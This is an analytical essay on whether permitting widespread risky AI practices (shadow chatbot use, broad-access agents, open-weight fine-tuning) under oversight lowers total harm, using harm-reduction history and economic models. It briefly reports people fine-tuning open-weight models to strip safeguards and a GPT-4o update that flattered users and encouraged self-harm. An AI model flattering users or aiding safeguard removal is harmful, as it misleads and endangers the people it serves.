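# Legalizing Widespread Unsafe AI Practices to Bring Them Under Oversight

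## The proposal and what it assumes

Conditional legalization means permitting a practice that a law, contract or workplace rule used to forbid, on terms that let someone oversee it. Governments have tried versions of it with drugs, gambling and unpaid taxes. In AI, the idea comes up wherever many people already do something risky despite a rule against it. The regulator, employer or AI company behind the rule then has to choose between enforcing it more strictly and allowing the practice under conditions. An employer deciding whether to lift a ban on chatbots faces much the same choice as a regulator, even though no law would change.

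*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) recounts how Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and banned generative AI tools for its staff. Such a ban is understandable because leaked code can't be recalled. But if employees at a company with such a ban find the chatbot useful, they might keep using it on their own phones and accounts, over a mobile connection the company does not run. Before the ban, the company's network could at least record which sites people visited. Afterward, the company would not know what data leaves it, who sends it or which provider receives it.

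Some workers secretly use AI tools that their employers prohibit. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight had employers that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants described keeping it on a personal laptop and off company machines. One spoke of being "very alert to not leave AI-generated materials that get me in trouble". These workers had an unusually strong motive, because AI tools let them read error logs and diagrams that a screen reader handles badly, and eight people are too few to show how common secret use is. But the interviews do show that secrecy can make things worse, because participants often needed a sighted colleague to check the AI's output for mistakes, and a worker hiding the tool can hardly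 ask for that.

### The AI practices in question

*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. It is the newest form of "shadow IT", the software that employees adopt without telling the IT department, usually to get their work done. Fortune (2025) reported that IT staff and executives often cannot see employees' use of personal chatbot accounts. Some employees use personal devices to hide their AI use, according to a vendor's survey in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, describes shadow AI as a persistent security concern.

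Shadow AI is hard to oversee partly because the tools have changed. Canale and Soulis point out that the first wave consisted of people pasting text into a website, where network controls could detect it. The current wave consists of agents. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent acts in a loop: a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. When an agent on a laptop contacts its model, the company's network controls can detect an encrypted connection but can't identify which program opened it. If the model runs on the laptop itself, they detect nothing.

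An *agent scaffold* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. Some researchers use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs the loop, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that this distinction does not hold in practice. Safety depends on how much the scaffold can access, and an agent normally acts with the privileges of the person who runs it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers, connects models from several companies to the operating system, so a request in plain language can become a command on the machine. The risky practice is giving a scaffold wide access, for example to files or the command line, and letting it act without asking.

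An *open-weight model* is one whose numerical parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and alter. People usually alter one by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further to adapt it to a task or change its behavior. Most reasons for doing this are ordinary, such as a hospital wanting a model trained on its forms. But people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

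Unlike permission for the other practices, permission to release open weights cannot be taken back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such a release as having "no undo button". Monitoring is hard for the same reason. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but the publisher of an open-weight model generally can do neither. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless treats the wide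 spread of these models as inevitable, which is one reason the question of terms arises.

### Forms of permission

A practice can be permitted to different degrees, and these differ in the *visibility* they give an overseer, which here means knowledge of who engages in the practice, how, and with what results. The table lists the forms of permission from weakest to strongest.

| Form | How it works | What the overseer learns |
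|---|---|---|
| Unenforced ban | The rule stands, but nobody acts on breaches | Almost nothing, beyond what individual managers happen to notice |
| Amnesty | The overseer forgives past breaches, often in return for coming forward | What the people who came forward did up to that date |
| Safe harbor | The overseer promises no penalty for conduct that meets stated conditions | How people who rely on the promise behave, if the conditions include records or reports |
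| Registration or license | People sign up, or pass a check, before they may engage in the practice | Who engages in it, and whatever the terms oblige them to report |
| Approved substitute | A safer or more observable version takes the place of the forbidden one | How people use the substitute, often in detail, but nothing about those who stay with the original |
| Full permission | The rule goes, and no conditions replace it | What people volunteer, and what surveys and accidents reveal |

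Visibility is probably highest under a license or an approved substitute, because the overseer still has something to withhold and can ask for information in exchange. Full permission removes the reason to hide a practice but also the reason to report it, so visibility does not rise steadily down the table.

Several of these forms, and their defects, appear in the interviews by Cha and colleagues. One participant, to whom other employees occasionally reported, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use that looked responsible, and so learned something about the practice that the company presumably did not. Another participant's employer had built its own chatbot for staff as an approved substitute, but it did not work for this employee because it was inaccessible to blind users. A third participant, whose employer allowed only certain vetted models, kept descriptions of the work deliberately vague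 for fear that details would bring restrictions. This last case is a problem for the whole proposal, because if an honest report can cause someone to lose permission, people will leave details out and the overseer may learn little from their reports.

### Where harm reduction came from

The argument for conditional permission borrows from *harm reduction*, a school of thought in public health. An early precedent came in 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, President of the Royal College of Physicians in Britain, proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin (*Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic*). The movement itself dates from the 1980s, and Drucker and Crofts (2017), in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, name AIDS as the main reason for it. People who injected drugs were passing HIV to one another through shared needles, and clean needles could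 prevent that even if people kept injecting.

Amsterdam opened one of the first needle exchanges in 1984, during an outbreak of hepatitis B and under pressure from a drug users' association called the Junkies' Union. The epidemiologist Des Jarlais (2017) writes in *Harm reduction in the USA* that a large pharmacy in the city center had stopped selling needles to drug users. When HIV tests then found the virus in over 30 percent of the city's injecting drug users, the health department quickly expanded the exchange.

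Elsewhere, needle exchanges often began illegally. The Sydney physician Alex Wodak sent the state health department 13 submissions asking for permission to start one, and the department declined or ignored them all, he recalls in O&G Magazine's *Standing up to the Grim Reaper* (2016). In November 1986 he and his colleagues started one anyway. Police and politicians objected that handing out needles sent the wrong message and would increase drug use, according to Griffith Review's *Weaponising privilege* (2020). In New York, the police effectively vetoed a pilot program in 1985. Jon Parker, who began handing out needles in 1986 as a public health student at Yale, was later arrested dozens of times, according to The Nation's *Needle Exchange Comes of Age*. Wodak estimates that half the world's needle programs started as civil disobedience. New Zealand established the first legally approved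 nationwide program in 1988, also after preparatory work by activists, writes Harris (2021) in *Creativity, care and 'messy' drug use*.

Legal status and visibility did not always go together in these years. San Francisco's syringe exchange operated underground for nearly four years from 1988, with volunteers moving syringes in a baby carriage, and collected data with researchers throughout. The city declared a public health emergency and funded the exchange in March 1992, according to the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *History of Health*. In New Haven, Connecticut, researchers tested returned syringes, so nobody had to watch anyone inject. As Des Jarlais explains, the proportion carrying HIV antibodies fell over time, which indicated that people were sharing less. In 1988 Congress barred federal money for exchanges until the health secretary found them "safe and effective". The government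 was also refusing to fund the research that could have settled the question, which shows how a prohibition can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to judge it.

The standard definition of harm reduction comes from *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), a book on tobacco by the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government. A harm reduction policy explicitly assumes that the undesired behavior may continue, and it aims to lower the total adverse consequences, including those from the continued behavior. Whether a policy reduces harm is a separate empirical question, and the Institute of Medicine warns that theory alone usually cannot answer it in advance. A policy that aims only at abstinence might turn out to reduce total harm the most. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) distinguishes discouraging a behavior, getting people to do less of it, and making each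 instance less damaging, and notes that a policy can pursue all three together.

### How permission can backfire

*Risk compensation* occurs when people take more risks because an activity has become safer. The usual example is better brakes. Drivers use them to go faster and follow more closely, so the brakes save fewer lives than engineers expect. The improvement can still be worthwhile. The Institute of Medicine interpreted the research on car safety as showing that drivers did speed more, but that deaths and injuries fell anyway.

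*Moral hazard* also makes people less careful, but because they expect someone else to bear the loss or forgive the breach. A cyclist with full theft insurance may stop using a second lock. An amnesty carries the same danger, since anyone who expects another one in a few years has less reason to obey the rule now.

Permission can also make a practice look approved or safe, and the resulting harm is its *legitimization cost*. Critics of free condoms in schools raised this worry when they said the policy would "send the wrong signal" to teenagers. Similarly, an employee who finds a chatbot on the company's approved list might conclude that somebody has checked its answers, when the company checked only where the data goes.

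*Displacement* is the movement of a restricted practice to another place, tool or provider. The Institute of Medicine describes destitute drinkers who turn to methylated spirits and other liquids unfit to drink when the liquor stores are shut in the early morning. Displacement is mainly an argument against bans, but it also applies to permission, because people will evade the terms of a license if those terms are burdensome enough.

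### The four conditions

The case for conditional legalization needs four things to be true, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. *A ban leaves much of the practice going.* Surveys, interviews and usage records from places with bans bear on this. A count of rule-breakers is not enough by itself, because the ban may have stopped many others. The useful comparison is with similar places that have no ban.

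2. *Permission brings the practice into view.* The best evidence sets what people disclose against an independent measure of what they do. Scientific publishing offers this for AI, since journals ask authors to declare their use of it and researchers can estimate the real amount from the text of the papers.

3. *Being in view makes the practice safer.* Here the evidence has to be about outcomes, such as infections, data leaks or damaged files, with and without oversight. Canale and Soulis call detection a precondition of governance but not a sufficient one. They cite a study of 27 unofficial IT systems which, once found, were open to several fates: the organization could shut a system down, replace it, or keep it under proper management. An overseer who finds a system and then does none of these has gained only knowledge.

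4. *Growth in use does not cancel the gain.* Total harm is harm per use, times uses per user, times the number of users, so a safer practice can still do more damage if enough people take it up. Drug policy and legal betting supply most of the evidence, because they have records from before and after the rules changed.

The case for legalization can fail if any one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, if a ban does stop most people, legalization would reveal little hidden use and could create a good deal of new use.

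### A scattered debate about AI

The AI debate on this question has no settled literature, only separate arguments whose participants seldom cite one another. An essay for risk managers from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2023) applied the idea of harm reduction to AI. Kembery (2024), in a Cambridge master's dissertation titled *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that small, hidden and open-weight models would become harder for regulators to see. Legal scholars focus on regulatory design. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, prefer flexible rules under human oversight to fixed barriers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a related dispute over whether to restrict AI models themselves or deal with harmful uses later. Writers on shadow AI in companies mostly work in security and use a different vocabulary.

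*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to a full statement of the argument. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a "governed alternative" pushes demand toward unofficial channels and foreign providers, so regulators see less without a proportionate drop in risk. Combining restrictions with an alternative, such as subsidized access to monitored cloud services, would keep more of the activity where someone can audit it, though people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers to let the models circulate and build monitoring into the chips that run them.

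The evidence Gomes offers is mostly about evasion. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which most of the security managers knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited chatbots. These examples make it plausible that people get around bans, but they don't show how much use the bans prevented, and neither comes from a place that tried permission instead. The preferred solution also depends on monitoring chips, which would have to replace a great deal of older hardware without monitoring features.

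## Theory: when permission with oversight lowers total harm

A ban that many people evade can still prevent more harm than permission would. The arithmetic for comparing the two is simple, but predicting what people will do is harder. Researchers have modeled when rule-breakers report themselves and when a rule makes matters worse.

### The break-even point

The formula for total harm comes from Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, who study drug policy, and appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter of its book on tobacco:

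*Total harm = harm per use × uses per user × number of users*

Suppose 1,000 employees each paste company documents into a banned chatbot 50 times a year, and the average paste does $2 of damage, for a total harm of $100,000 a year. Allowing the chatbot on monitored company accounts should lower the damage per paste, but it will probably attract new users and lead existing ones to paste more. If the number of users and the number of pastes per user each rise by 20 percent, total pastes rise by 44 percent, because the two factors multiply.

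To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of use that comes under oversight, *a* the fraction by which oversight cuts the harm of each use it covers, and *g* the growth in use that permission causes. Average harm per use falls to (1 − *sa*) times its old level, while the amount of use rises to (1 + *g*) times its old level. Total harm falls only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *sa*) is less than 1, which rearranges to:

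*g < sa / (1 − sa)*

If oversight cuts harm by 40 percent and covers all use, *sa* is 0.4, and total harm falls as long as use grows by less than 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent. If oversight covers only half of use, the limit drops to 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Cut in harm per use | A quarter of use covered | Half of use covered | All use covered |
|---|---|---|---|
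| 20% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 40% | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 18% | 43% | 150% |
| 80% | 25% | 67% | 400% |

Coverage matters as much as the quality of oversight, because *s* and *a* appear only as a product. An employer might design a strict approval process that makes each use it covers 80 percent safer. But if the paperwork keeps three quarters of use outside the process, use can grow no more before total harm rises than it could under a light check that makes all use 20 percent safer.

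Only the growth in use that permission causes should count toward the limit. AI use has been rising in many places whatever the rules, so an employer that lifts a ban and sees use rise by 120 percent in a year should compare itself with similar employers that kept theirs. If use at those employers rose by 80 percent, permission accounts for growth of about 22 percent (2.2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.22), which is well within the limit for many of the cases in the table.

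The condition is simpler if lifting a ban brings back only the use it prevented. Permission then leads to less harm exactly when the ban prevents a smaller fraction of use than *sa*, the fraction of harm that oversight removes. If oversight covers half of use and cuts the harm from that half by 40 percent, it removes 20 percent of the harm. A ban that prevents more than 20 percent of use is then the better policy, even if it fails to stop 70 percent.

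Secrecy strengthens the case for permission. If people who hide their use can't ask a colleague to check the output, and this makes each hidden use 25 percent more harmful, a ban that prevents 20 percent of use doesn't reduce total harm (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Risk compensation weakens the case. Suppose a safeguard would make each use 40 percent safer if nobody changed their behavior. If people respond by taking 25 percent more risk, each use is only 25 percent safer (0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75). Even if the safeguard covers every use, the amount use can grow before permission increases total harm then falls from 67 percent to 33 percent.

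Growth may also take years to show up. According to the Institute of Medicine, lower perceived danger can raise the number of users because more people start, fewer quit, and more of those who quit go back. If the practice is habit-forming, an early measurement of *g* will be too low.

The formula makes the strong assumption that new use will have the same mix of overseen and hidden use as the old. If all newcomers use the permitted channel instead, they do less harm, and the limit when half of the old use is covered rises from 25 to 33 percent. The formula also assumes that someone can add the harms up. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, doubt that anyone can do this exactly, and ask what common unit could measure both battered children and burglaries. They still recommend minimizing total harm as the overall goal, with reducing use as a principal means to it.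 The total should include the harms of the ban itself, since the Institute of Medicine counts enforcement spending and state intrusion as harms.

### When the riskiest users stay hidden

A single figure for harm per use can mislead badly, because some uses are far more harmful than others. Caulkins and Reuter compare one use of a prohibited drug by a pregnant woman, recovering from addiction, who injects heroin with an HIV-contaminated needle, with one by an employed adult who uses marijuana at home on a Friday night. Total harm can also rise while use falls. US emergency rooms recorded many more cases involving cocaine in years when a household survey showed the number of cocaine users dropping. Fewer than 4 percent of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help for their drug use, so the small group at serious risk could grow while the much larger group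 of light users shrank.

Suppose 100 people each use an AI tool once. Ninety are careful and cause 1 unit of harm each, while the other ten are reckless and cause 9 units each. Total harm is 180 units, half of it from the reckless ten.

If a cross-section of 50 people comes under oversight (45 careful and 5 reckless), a 40 percent cut in their harm removes 36 units, or 20 percent of the total. Use can then grow by up to 25 percent, as before, without raising total harm. If all 50 are careful, the same cut removes only 20 units, or 11 percent, and use can grow by only 12.5 percent. In both cases, the overseer would report that half of the users had joined. If only the ten reckless people joined, participation would be 10 percent, but the cut would still remove 36 units.

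Careful AI users are probably more likely to register than reckless ones. The Institute of Medicine cites research suggesting that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to wear seat belts when a law requires it. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own forms has little reason to avoid a register, but someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards has a strong reason to. Targets can make this worse. Caulkins and Reuter point out that an agency trying to minimize the number of drug users will concentrate on light users, whose behavior is easiest to change. An AI regulator trying to maximize registrations would have the same incentive to concentrate on the users who are easiest to register.

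### Rare catastrophes

When many people each have a small chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting each person's risk by 40 percent can lower the chance of at least one catastrophe only slightly. Suppose 5,000 people run a powerful AI agent, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.3 percent. If oversight cuts each person's risk by 40 percent, that chance falls to 95.0 percent.

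The expected number of catastrophes falls from five a year to three. Whether this is a large gain depends on what the catastrophe is. If each one wipes out a single company's records, two fewer companies lose their records each year on average, and the total-harm formula gives the right answer. But if the first catastrophe would be so bad that later ones hardly matter, oversight mainly delays it, lengthening the average wait from about ten weeks to about seventeen.

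To get the chance down to 10 percent, oversight would have to cut each person's risk by about 98 percent. A ban that stopped 40 percent of the users would leave the same 95.0 percent chance, and to reach 10 percent it would have to leave only about 105 of the 5,000 users. So the calculation doesn't favor bans over oversight. At this scale, modest oversight and a ban that many users ignore are both inadequate, and anyone worried about such an outcome should look for ways to make the tool itself much safer or to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

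With 50 users instead of 5,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 percent, and the same oversight lowers it to 3.0 percent, nearly the full 40 percent improvement. If permission let a practice grow from 50 users to 5,000, that growth would raise the chance of a catastrophe far more than the oversight would lower it.

The independence assumption is doubtful for software, because thousands of people may run the same program with the same flaw. In the extreme case, either every agent would fail or none would. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 0.1 percent however many people ran an agent, but a catastrophe would involve all of them. Shared flaws also make visibility more valuable, because one honest report may be enough for the developer to fix the program for everyone.

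### Why rule-breakers would report themselves

Oversight often depends on people reporting their own conduct. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes when they will do so. In its basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act by comparing their gain with the expected penalty. An authority examines some of them at random and fines the guilty. It can also let anyone who admits the act pay a fixed charge and avoid examination.

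If the authority detects 10 percent of offenders and fines them 1,000, an offender who stays silent pays 100 on average. Someone who cares only about the average will report if the charge for reporting is just under 100. This option barely changes who commits the act, because a person who gains 150 from it goes ahead with or without the option, and a person who gains 60 holds back either way. But it saves the authority effort. If 200 people out of 1,000 commit the act and the authority examines 10 percent of those who haven't reported, it carries out 100 examinations without self-reporting and 80 with it. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a certain charge instead of risking the full fine.

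The authority has little freedom in setting the charge. At 300, nobody reports. At 20, every offender reports, but the practice grows because people who gain between 20 and 100 from the act now find it worthwhile. For someone using AI at work, the "charge" would include the forms, the monitoring and the risk of annoying a manager. An employer that makes these burdens very light should expect existing users to report their use, but also new people to start. This may be acceptable if oversight makes the practice safe enough to meet the break-even condition.

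This depends on the authority's ability to find people who stay silent. If it could detect only 1 percent of them, silence would cost 10 on average, and a charge of 99 would bring in nobody. If it could detect none, it would have to charge nothing or pay people to report, and it couldn't enforce any conditions that people found burdensome. Legalization therefore can't simply replace policing, because people will take the permitted route only while the forbidden one carries some risk. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, some examination is always worth its cost once people can report themselves, whereas without self-reporting the best amount may be zero.

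Kaplow and Shavell also note that, in practice, people may stay silent because the discount is too small or because they underestimate the penalty. Some don't know that a rule covers them, such as a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Others know that they are unusually unlikely to be caught. Someone who faces a 2 percent chance of detection instead of 10 expects to lose only 20 by staying silent, and will turn down a deal that costs 99. The people best at hiding therefore don't come forward, and if they are also the most reckless, the overseer ends up overseeing only the 50 careful users from the earlier example.

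When the model is extended to cover acts of different severity, it implies that the authority should most often check people who report nothing, less often those who admit minor acts, and never those who admit the worst acts. People who have done something serious are tempted to confess to something smaller, but nobody gains by confessing to something worse than what they did. By this logic, audits of registered AI users should focus on those who describe their use as low-risk.

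Self-reporting doesn't reduce the work of enforcement when the overseer has to watch everyone anyway. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, if some drivers announced in advance that they planned to speed, the police would still need about as many officers on the roadside to catch the others. Similarly, a company that scans all its network traffic still has to scan it when one employee self-reports.

Kaplow and Shavell's main model also leaves out the benefit that matters most to conditional legalization, which is that a report can help reduce the harm an act causes. In the model, a report only lowers enforcement costs. They mention the other benefit in a footnote, which says that early news of a toxic spill may help limit its effects. They also assume that the authority keeps its side of the deal. A worker who fears that an honest description of AI use will lead to new restrictions expects a greater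 penalty than the official one, and may reasonably choose not to report.

### Rules that conflict with what people already do

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses the chance of detection. But in many settings, colleagues and business partners detect most violations. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites 2014 data on workplace fraud in which tips led to 42 percent of initial detections and law enforcement agencies to 2 percent. In the paper's model, the chance of detection depends on how many other people break the law.

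Each person in the model chooses a level of some behavior, such as tax evasion, and the law sets a maximum. People are then paired at random. Partners do better when their behavior is similar. For example, a business that declares all its sales has trouble dealing with one that hides half of them. A law-abiding partner reports a law-breaking one, who pays a fine and has to reduce the behavior to the legal limit. Law-breakers don't report anyone, because an investigation would expose them too.

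Suppose the government detects 5 percent of violations on its own, and the rest are caught only when the law-breaker's partner is law-abiding. If 80 percent of people obey the law, a law-breaker has an 81 percent chance of being caught (5 percent plus 80 percent of the remaining 95). If only 20 percent obey, the chance is 24 percent. With a fine of 1,000, the expected fine drops from 810 to 240. This tempts more people to break the law, which lowers the chance of detection again. The same law and fine can therefore lead to everyone obeying or to a large group ignoring the law.

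A sudden, severe tightening can push a society into the bad outcome. In the multigenerational version of the model, older people used to the old limit don't want to report a newcomer who behaves as they do, because forcing the newcomer down to the new limit would make their behavior match less closely. The newcomers foresee this, and all of them break the law. Some later generations obey, but law-breaking settles at the highest level that can sustain itself. If the government reaches the same strict limit in small steps, everyone complies throughout. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking, which governments banned first in public places such as restaurants and later in offices, with norms changing along the way.

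These results hold where official enforcement is weak and people care strongly about fitting in. Both conditions may well hold in an office where a whole team already relies on a chatbot. Under a sudden total ban, employees would be expected to report colleagues for doing what they do themselves. In the model, a slightly looser law can sometimes eliminate the bad outcome and lead to full compliance. For an employer, this might mean allowing chatbots for ordinary text but forbidding them for customer records. Most employees would then be within the rules and have no reason to shield the few who weren't.

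An overly strict rule can also weaken other rules. Acemoglu and Jackson extend the model to two laws and show that when one is too strict, people who break it can no longer report violations of the other. They suggest that decriminalizing minor offenses could make people in high-crime areas more willing to help the police with serious ones. Similarly, an employee who secretly uses a banned chatbot can't easily report that a colleague's AI agent has been copying customer data to an outside server, because the investigators may look at both of their laptops.

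This is a good argument for permission, but an employer could recover some of the lost information while keeping its ban. In the model, whistle-blowing greatly increases when law-breakers can report others without punishment, so the employer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports a worse breach. That would avoid approving the practice or attracting many new users.

In the model, looser rules are not always better. When one partner's bad behavior seriously harms the other, a stricter law increases compliance because people want to keep the right to complain. Higher fines reduce the number of law-breakers, but those who remain commit worse violations because they expect to deal with more extreme partners. Enforcement is also weaker where law-breakers can seek each other out. For example, users of a forbidden AI tool who swap advice in their own online group have little to fear from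 each other.

Acemoglu and Jackson's model makes two assumptions that matter especially for AI. It assumes that partners can see each other's behavior, but people often can't see what someone types into a phone. It also assumes that a law affects norms only by changing what people do. As Acemoglu and Jackson summarize it, *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) instead proposes that people behave well partly to show others, or themselves, what kind of person they are, and that laws may signal what society thinks of a behavior. If so, lifting a ban does some harm by legitimizing the behavior, which the model leaves out.

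### Amnesties that people expect

An amnesty can lead existing users to come forward, but it encourages new breaches if people expect another amnesty. *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties* (Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner, 2014) models this for taxes. A taxpayer first decides how much income to declare. The government may then announce an amnesty, in which the taxpayer can declare more and pay the tax due without a fine. After that, the authorities may discover any income still hidden. Taxpayers give less weight to later payments and fines than to money they keep today, and the fine on each additional dollar rises with the amount hidden.

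For example, suppose a taxpayer has an income of 100, faces a 30 percent tax rate and a 30 percent chance of detection, and values a payment next period at 80 percent of one today. The fine is one-sixtieth of the square of the hidden income. If no amnesty is possible, the taxpayer hides 37.5. If there is an even chance of an amnesty, the taxpayer hides 45 and plans to declare 15 of it if the amnesty comes. When it comes, hidden income falls to 30, and the government can announce that the amnesty brought in 15 of undeclared income. When it doesn't, 45 stays hidden. Hidden income therefore averages 37.5, the same as when no amnesty is possible.

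Expecting an amnesty can also make one more likely. People who think one is coming declare less, so the government collects less and has more reason to announce an amnesty. Records from US states between 1981 and 2011 fit this account, since a state was more likely to hold an amnesty when more of the other states had held one the year before. The same logic would apply to an AI regulator, which could be short of information rather than revenue. If developers expect forgiveness in two years, they have less reason to register now, and when fewer register, the case for forgiveness is stronger.

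Kaplow and Shavell's standing discount avoids much of this problem because it is always available and the reduced penalty is set to keep deterrence unchanged. Similarly, the IMF working paper *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) concludes that a reduced penalty for people who voluntarily disclose evasion may be right in general, but that short-lived amnesties are unlikely to raise enough revenue to justify the risk to future compliance. A one-time amnesty can still make sense when the rules are about to change, for instance when a new license replaces a ban. But it works only if people believe it will not be repeated, and each new amnesty makes that harder to believe.

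Bayer and colleagues assume that taxpayers foresee their own future choices and know how likely an amnesty is. Many people breaking a workplace AI rule have probably never thought about amnesties. A first amnesty might therefore do little damage to compliance, but it might also lead people to expect a second.

### Which company the terms should bind

The terms of permission can make a practice less safe even if everyone comes under oversight and obeys them. Often one company builds a general AI model and another fine-tunes it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one of the two companies.

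In the one-attribute version of the game, safety is a single number. The base developer moves first and gives the model some level of safety. The fine-tuner sees this level and can add to it. Revenue is proportional to the final level, so buyers pay for safety, and the two companies split the revenue in proportions fixed beforehand. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

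Suppose revenue is 2 for each unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives an amount equal to the final level of safety and pays the square of what it contributed. The fine-tuner maximizes its profit by adding 0.5, the point where a little more safety would cost as much as it brings in. The developer contributes 0.5 for the same reason. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

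Now the regulator requires the fine-tuner to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9 and requires nothing of the developer. This lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9, because the developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the fine-tuner to supply the whole 0.9. The fine-tuner's cost rises to 0.81, which leaves a profit of 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.90 at no cost, more than the 0.75 it earned before.

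The table compares this with two stricter sets of rules in the same example.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and fine-tuner 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

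With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the fine-tuner backfires if it is set anywhere between 0.75 and 1.0. Below that range, the developer still prefers to contribute. Above it, safety improves, but the fine-tuner makes no profit, and the developer contributes just enough to keep it from quitting. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum of this kind backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both receive a share.

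Rules for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. The companies could choose the same safety levels without rules, but each pays the full cost of its extra safety and receives only half of the revenue it generates. If the developer voluntarily contributed 0.6, the fine-tuner would still add only 0.5, and the developer would earn 0.74, slightly less than if it had not raised its contribution. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other to contribute more too. Laufer and colleagues prove that a matched pair of requirements just above the unregulated levels increases safety and both companies' profits for any division of the revenue under which both take part.

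They also solved 49,686 versions of a more complex game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the fine-tuner again backfired, and the rules that benefited both companies fell about equally on them.

This is a problem for conditional legalization, which usually imposes its terms on whoever asks for permission. A regulator that lets hospitals use fine-tuned models if they guarantee a certain level of safety may give the original developer a reason to do less about safety. In the break-even formula, *a* would then be negative, and permission would raise total harm even if nobody new took up the practice.

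It is unclear how often this happens outside Laufer and colleagues' model, which assumes that buyers reward safety, that both companies know each other's costs, and that both comply with the minimum safety standard. A developer with thousands of customers, some of them unregulated, might not lower its standards because of a rule that applies to only a few of them. The model also assumes that the fine-tuner can only add to the safety the developer provided. But some people fine-tune open-weight models to remove the safeguards, and in those cases the developer's safety work helps only if it is hard to undo.

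## Evidence from drug and tobacco policy

Permitting a risky practice lowers total harm only if the safety it adds outweighs the growth in use. Drug and tobacco policy have long records of both effects. Researchers cannot randomly assign drug policies to cities, so they rely on natural experiments, comparing places that changed a policy with similar places that did not. Such a comparison can fail if something else changed at the same time. In North America, fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, took over one regional drug market after another from about 2013.

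### Syringe exchange

In 1995 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that syringe exchanges reduced an important risk factor for HIV. According to the Institute of Medicine, the panel found no credible evidence that participants injected more often or that exchanges led other people to start injecting. But the evidence on drug use came from self-reports, and a study of participants can easily miss an increase in drug use among people who never visit an exchange.

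Packham (2019), in *Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?*, compared US counties that opened a syringe exchange between 2008 and 2016 with counties that didn't. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2 percent after an opening, but opioid deaths and hospitalizations rose. According to *Academic sparring*, an article about the research, HIV and overdose trends in the two groups had matched before the exchanges opened, which makes the comparison more believable.

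Both results could be true, because a clean needle prevents infection but not overdose. If an exchange leads people to inject even slightly more, HIV can fall while overdoses rise. Similarly, a company chatbot account might keep documents private but give as many wrong answers as any other chatbot. If employees use it more, the company may have fewer leaks but more mistakes.

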